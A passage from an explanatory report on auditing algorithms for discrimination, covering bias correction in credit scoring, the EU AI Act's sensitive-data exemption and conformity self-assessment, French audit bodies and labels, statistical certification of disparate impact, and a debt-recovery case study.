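He also showed how a bank might use such information to correct a bias. In his credit example, he trained separate models for men and women and lowered the threshold for women from a predicted probability of 0.5 to 0.3 for the random forest and 0.2 for the simple tree. This brought the error rates closer together and reduced the disparate impact, although the bank would take more risk. He considered this a justified degree of positive discrimination. It is legally risky under the penal code, because the bank would lend to a woman with a score of 0.4 but not to a man with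 the same score.

Loubes came closest to commenting on this part of the Act in his July 2026 slides. He presented a bank's risk score as a high-risk case under the AI Act and concluded that "fairness through ignorance", which means leaving out the sensitive variable, no longer suits AI models. His conclusion agrees with the reasoning behind the exemption, but in the slides he doesn't discuss the exemption or take a position on articles 13, 15 or 86.

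The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Digital Omnibus, deleted article 10(5) and moved its exemption to a new article 4a. The exemption now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of all other AI systems and models. The Commission had wanted to relax the test from strict necessity to simple necessity. The EU's data protection bodies opposed this in January 2026, the National Law Review reported. Lawmakers restored the stricter test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

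An organisation that relies on article 4a must meet several conditions:

- It can't do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits reuse of the data, secures it with measures such as pseudonymisation, and controls and documents access.
- It doesn't pass the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
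- It records why it needed the data.

The exemption already applies, so companies can prepare for the high-risk duties of December 2027. Outside high-risk systems, it allows them to test for bias but does not require it. For example, a bank can choose whether to check if an AI system that only sets interest rates disadvantages an ethnic group. A bank that uses logistic regression may not have this permission, because it is unclear whether the Act counts that method as AI.

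Article 4a also doesn't oblige applicants to reveal their ethnic origin, so a bank that has never collected this information may still have no data to test with. If it does have the data, the ban on access by other parties makes it harder to bring in an outside auditor.

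## Who should check algorithms: audits, labels and certification

A bank that may lawfully test its score for bias still has to convince applicants that the result is honest. Besse and colleagues addressed this problem at the end of the 2018 article, arguing that no one could check the fairness of algorithms single-handedly because the task combines difficult statistics with law and social science. They wanted several kinds of body to share the work.

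### What the four authors proposed

Some of these bodies were public: the CNIL, the competition authority, the consumer fraud office, and the French and European courts. The authors asked whether these public bodies had the means to do the job, but did not answer. They also listed news organisations such as ProPublica, NGOs that work with data, and collaborative platforms such as TransAlgo, an Inria project for sharing tools to test algorithms. They thought these were only starting out and would be hard to fund.

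In August 2020 the French government created PEReN, a unit that provides data science expertise to the agencies regulating digital platforms, according to the trade publication ActuIA. PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2023* lists its aims as pooling technical skills and understanding how platforms and AI systems work. A 2019 bill planned for a staff of twenty, according to the think tank Institut Montaigne in *Algorithmes* (2020). A team of that size could help investigate a large platform, but it couldn't examine every lender's credit-scoring system.

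The four authors also had some hope for professional ethics. They mentioned codes of conduct and the Hippocratic oath for data scientists that the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil had proposed. Statisticians already had such codes, but the authors warned against copying them without thought. Informed consent, for example, means something different when a website collects it.

Their last suggestion was a voluntary, independent label, which a company would receive after an audit had confirmed that it used data fairly. They named two firms that offered this, O'Neil's company ORCAA and the start-up Maathics. They didn't say what an auditor should measure or what result would be good enough. Apart from the possible duty to display error rates, they thought it too early for new legislation, partly because research on the subject was only two or three years old.

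According to Institut Montaigne, Maathics's "Fair data use" label lasted one year. An auditing algorithm examined a client company's algorithm for sensitive variables, transparency and fair treatment. The audit also covered the GDPR and the client's own rules on social responsibility.

### What a statistical guarantee can certify

Loubes's chair at ANITI, which began the following year, had a more demanding goal. ANITI says strong theoretical guarantees are an important requirement for certifying that an algorithm behaves fairly. The public has to trust the auditor who awards a label, whereas a theorem gives a test's error rate, provided the theorem's assumptions hold.

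Suppose an auditor wants to certify that a lender's DI is above 0.8. The lender accepts 40.5% of applicants from the protected group, who make up a fifth of all applicants, and 45% of everyone else, so its DI is 0.9. By the formula given earlier, the auditor needs about 2,800 applicants for the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 0.8. A lender with a true DI of exactly 0.8 would pass by chance about one time in forty.

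This certificate would cover one measure, one version of the algorithm and one population of applicants. The lender's error rates could still differ between groups, and the result might no longer hold once the lender retrained its model or attracted different customers. The certificate would also provide little information about small groups. If self-employed people made up 3% of applicants, the auditor would need about 92,000 applicants in all to certify the same ratio among them.

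Loubes has since pointed out some of these limits himself. In their part of the April 2025 slides by Loubes and colleagues, he and Risser showed that different subsamples of the same test data gave different measures of bias, and concluded that subsampling cannot certify an algorithm's bias. This seems too sweeping for a sample that the auditor draws at random, because a confidence interval allows for that variation. The variation is a serious problem when the company supplies the sample, and they warned that a dishonest company could choose one that looks representative but hides a bias. They recommended also calculating how bad the measure could get if the data were slightly different.

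### The study of unpaid telephone bills

The same slides contain a practical case, the debt-recovery audit by Loubes, Rottembourg and Sourial.

A single telephone operator can have several million unpaid bills, worth over 100 million euros a year. To recover the money cheaply, operators use fixed rules and predictive scores to decide whether to email, text or telephone a customer, or send a bailiff. The team worked on 900,000 closed cases from the first three months of 2023, which came through a private debt-recovery company in France. Recovery took from 0 to 80 days. The operator cut off the line after 10 days and passed the case to a collection agency after 80.

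The team compared recovery times by customers' age, sex and how long they had been customers. It then studied six models that predicted whether a customer would pay by day 20. The slides refer to "our best model", so the team apparently built the models itself. Its results therefore concern those models, not how the operator treated its customers.

The best model had a DI of 0.98 between men and women on 300,000 test cases, close to perfect equality. The team then searched for combinations of characteristics where the ratio was much lower. Its program picked 1,000 random neighbourhoods in the data, calculated the DI in each and kept the worst. It repeated this seven times. In about ten seconds, the program could find a region covering nearly 3% of customers where men were disadvantaged and the DI was as low as 0.4, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.65. A label based on the overall ratio would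 not have revealed this disparity.

The evidence for this particular disparity is weaker than it looks. By the earlier formula, an interval this wide means that in at least one of the two groups, no more than about 20 people got the favourable prediction. The program also searched thousands of neighbourhoods, and some of them would have had a low ratio by chance. An ordinary confidence interval does not account for this. The safest check would be to measure the same region again in cases the program had not yet used.

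The team cautioned that auditors need to rule out chance. It advised switching each customer's sex, as in the 2018 article, but noted that this is not always enough. It also wanted auditors to compare a model with the manual rules it replaced, which might have been very biased too. The region the search found depended on the model and the fairness measure. The team called a DI below 0.8 sufficient "journalistically", but a court would also ask whether the operator had a legitimate reason for the difference.

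### Testing without access to the code

In the telephone study the team had the customers' data. Outside auditors often have neither data nor code, and can only send inputs to an algorithm and record what comes back. Researchers call this black-box auditing. Rottembourg described it in 2022 as the core challenge of the Regalia project, and set out what such a test has to achieve:

- The queries must be statistically representative and reveal what the algorithm really does.
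- The company must not easily recognise them as tests, or it could change its answers.
- They must cover enough kinds of behaviour to detect any significant harm.
- They must not disrupt the service or take too long to compute.

It is hard to cover many kinds of behaviour with few queries, so an auditor has to choose each one carefully. Rottembourg suggests borrowing from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler with a limited number of plays must decide when to try a new slot machine and when to return to the one that has paid best. An auditor could similarly divide queries between customers not yet examined and those for whom earlier answers suggested a bias. Le Merrer (2023), another Inria researcher, considers it impractical to reconstruct the whole algorithm for systems of this size and recommends testing only chosen properties.

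This approach suits public platforms best. The campaigners who investigated Facebook could buy job adverts like any other customer. To test a bank in the same way, they would have had to submit hundreds of false loan applications, each with a believable income and credit history. Even for platforms, researchers want more data than the public can see. *Réponse à la consultation publique sur l’accès aux données des plateformes* (2023), which Inria submitted under Regalia's name, called access to platform data for research a central issue. Rottembourg expected EU law on large platforms to give accredited experts more access, and thought it might lead trusted third parties to certify some algorithms.

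It is unclear whether Regalia still exists as a formal team. In 2023 it was an Inria pilot project. RNSR's *REGALIA Régulation de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2025), an entry in the national registry of research units dated 3 November 2025, lists Loubes as the contact and 2025 as the year of creation. It marks the unit as closed but gives no closing date or explanation. Loubes's home page lists Regalia as a current project, but that page is dated January 2025, before the registry entry.

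### Keeping records from the start

Besse, who co-wrote the 2018 article, became much more sceptical about audits of finished systems. *Anticiper les Risques Juridiques des Systèmes d'IA* (2021), which Besse wrote alone, concludes that such an audit is impossible unless the developer has fully documented the system, from data collection onwards.

He thought the two-CV test did not work on algorithms, because a model trained without people's sex can pass it and still disadvantage women. In his example with the American income data, such a model got a ratio of 0.90 on the test, too close to 1 to reveal any discrimination. An auditor could use realistic data instead, but would need to know the field thoroughly and might still test only some situations. Unless the developer had recorded the system's purpose and which people it was meant to assess, nobody could tell whether the test matched the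 system's real use.

Besse wanted regulators or specialised firms to have the skills to audit these records. They would check whether the training data were representative, how the developer had measured errors and bias, and who was monitoring the system in use. The company would have to prove that it had taken the necessary steps. In 2018 he and his co-authors had seen some promise in voluntary ethical codes, but by 2021 he considered a legal framework indispensable and accused large technology companies of using ethical principles to hold off regulation.

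Outsiders found a large disparity in Facebook's job adverts without any internal records, so "impossible" is too strong. A few well-chosen tests can reveal a bias, but showing that a system has no serious bias requires knowing whom it is used on and testing all of those groups, which outsiders could not have done for Facebook without its records. Besse's argument is convincing for this second task. Auditors also need to run their own tests, because the company writes the records. An auditor who read that the telephone model had a DI of 0.98 would have had no reason to suspect a problem among 3% of customers.

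### Who pays, and who has to take part

The four authors called their label independent but did not discuss who would choose and pay the auditor. If the audited company does both, it can look for a lenient auditor or keep quiet about a failed audit. Making audits compulsory would stop it from keeping quiet about a failure, but it could still look for a lenient auditor.

Institut Montaigne opposed a general law on algorithmic bias. Its working group, which included employees of Microsoft, IBM and Uber, preferred to apply existing discrimination law. It argued that there were few proven cases in Europe, that algorithms had too many different uses for one set of rules, and that the state could not check them all in advance. The small number of proven cases is weak evidence that bias is rare, because companies rarely record ethnic origin and applicants can't see how others were treated.

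But for algorithms that affect people's rights, safety or access to essential services, Institut Montaigne went further than the four authors. It wanted developers to disclose what data they used and what the algorithm was meant to achieve. People could appeal against a decision, and the developer would have to prove that it had not discriminated. In the most sensitive cases, the state or an outside firm would audit the algorithm, as accountants audit company accounts. Companies pay those accountants too, but many companies must by law have an audit, and the profession is regulated.

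The institute also noted that an audit can quickly go out of date because developers keep changing their algorithms. It suggested giving auditors a secure connection to test important algorithms continuously. It thought no label could guarantee that an algorithm was unbiased, and preferred labels for data quality or for a company's internal checks. But it also recommended the "Fair data use" label, whose audit, it said, guaranteed there was no discrimination.

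### Self-assessment under the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before the system goes on sale or into use. For credit scores, hiring tools and most other Annex III systems, the provider does this alone. It checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration that the system complies with the Act, and adds the CE mark.

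Outside bodies have a larger role in checking other kinds of AI. A provider of biometric systems must use one if it has not fully applied harmonised standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing procedure, which often involves an outside body.

The Act requires much of the documentation that Besse wanted, but no independent auditor has to read it before a bank starts using a credit-scoring system. Authorities can demand the documentation and training data later and, under stricter conditions, the source code. In French finance, the ACPR should take on this task, but in July 2026 it was still waiting for Parliament to confirm its appointment.

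Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements it covers. Companies may ignore the standard, but must then show compliance another way. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025, but the finished standards had not appeared by July 2026.

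A standard on bias could specify which ratio a bank should calculate, for which groups and with what allowance for uncertainty. French law does not specify any of these. But Saporta regarded the choice of a fairness measure as an ethical one, and a technical committee that includes industry experts would be making it. Loubes takes part in this work, but his home page does not list which standards he has worked on or what he has argued for, so there is no basis for attributing any particular provision to him.

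### What happens after an audit

An audit achieves little if nobody acts on it. The journalist Hubert Guillaud (2026) raised this problem in *Auditer l'IA*, his review of *Auditing AI*, a 2026 book by eleven authors, most of them researchers. They define an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the main claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system, and believe that audits help to secure fairness and serve democracy. Guillaud drew a less hopeful lesson from their examples.

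One of them is an earlier dispute over Facebook, which ProPublica accused in 2016 of letting advertisers discriminate in choosing who saw their adverts. Facebook repeatedly said that it had solved the problem, but journalists and researchers kept finding new evidence of discrimination. The US Justice Department did not reach a settlement with Meta until 2022. The company paid only 115,000 dollars, but it also had to remove the feature responsible and accept regular independent audits.

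Guillaud still considers audits the least bad option. He worries that they have become the main way of regulating AI everywhere, and that they will lose their effectiveness if they become the only one. The 2018 article is less exposed to this criticism than a scheme based on labels alone, because it also relied on courts, regulators and the press. But someone still has to be able to impose a penalty, which the Défenseur des droits could not do in the French Facebook case. Under the AI Act, providers that breach their duties for high-risk AI systems face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher. For credit and hiring, those duties only begin in December 2027.
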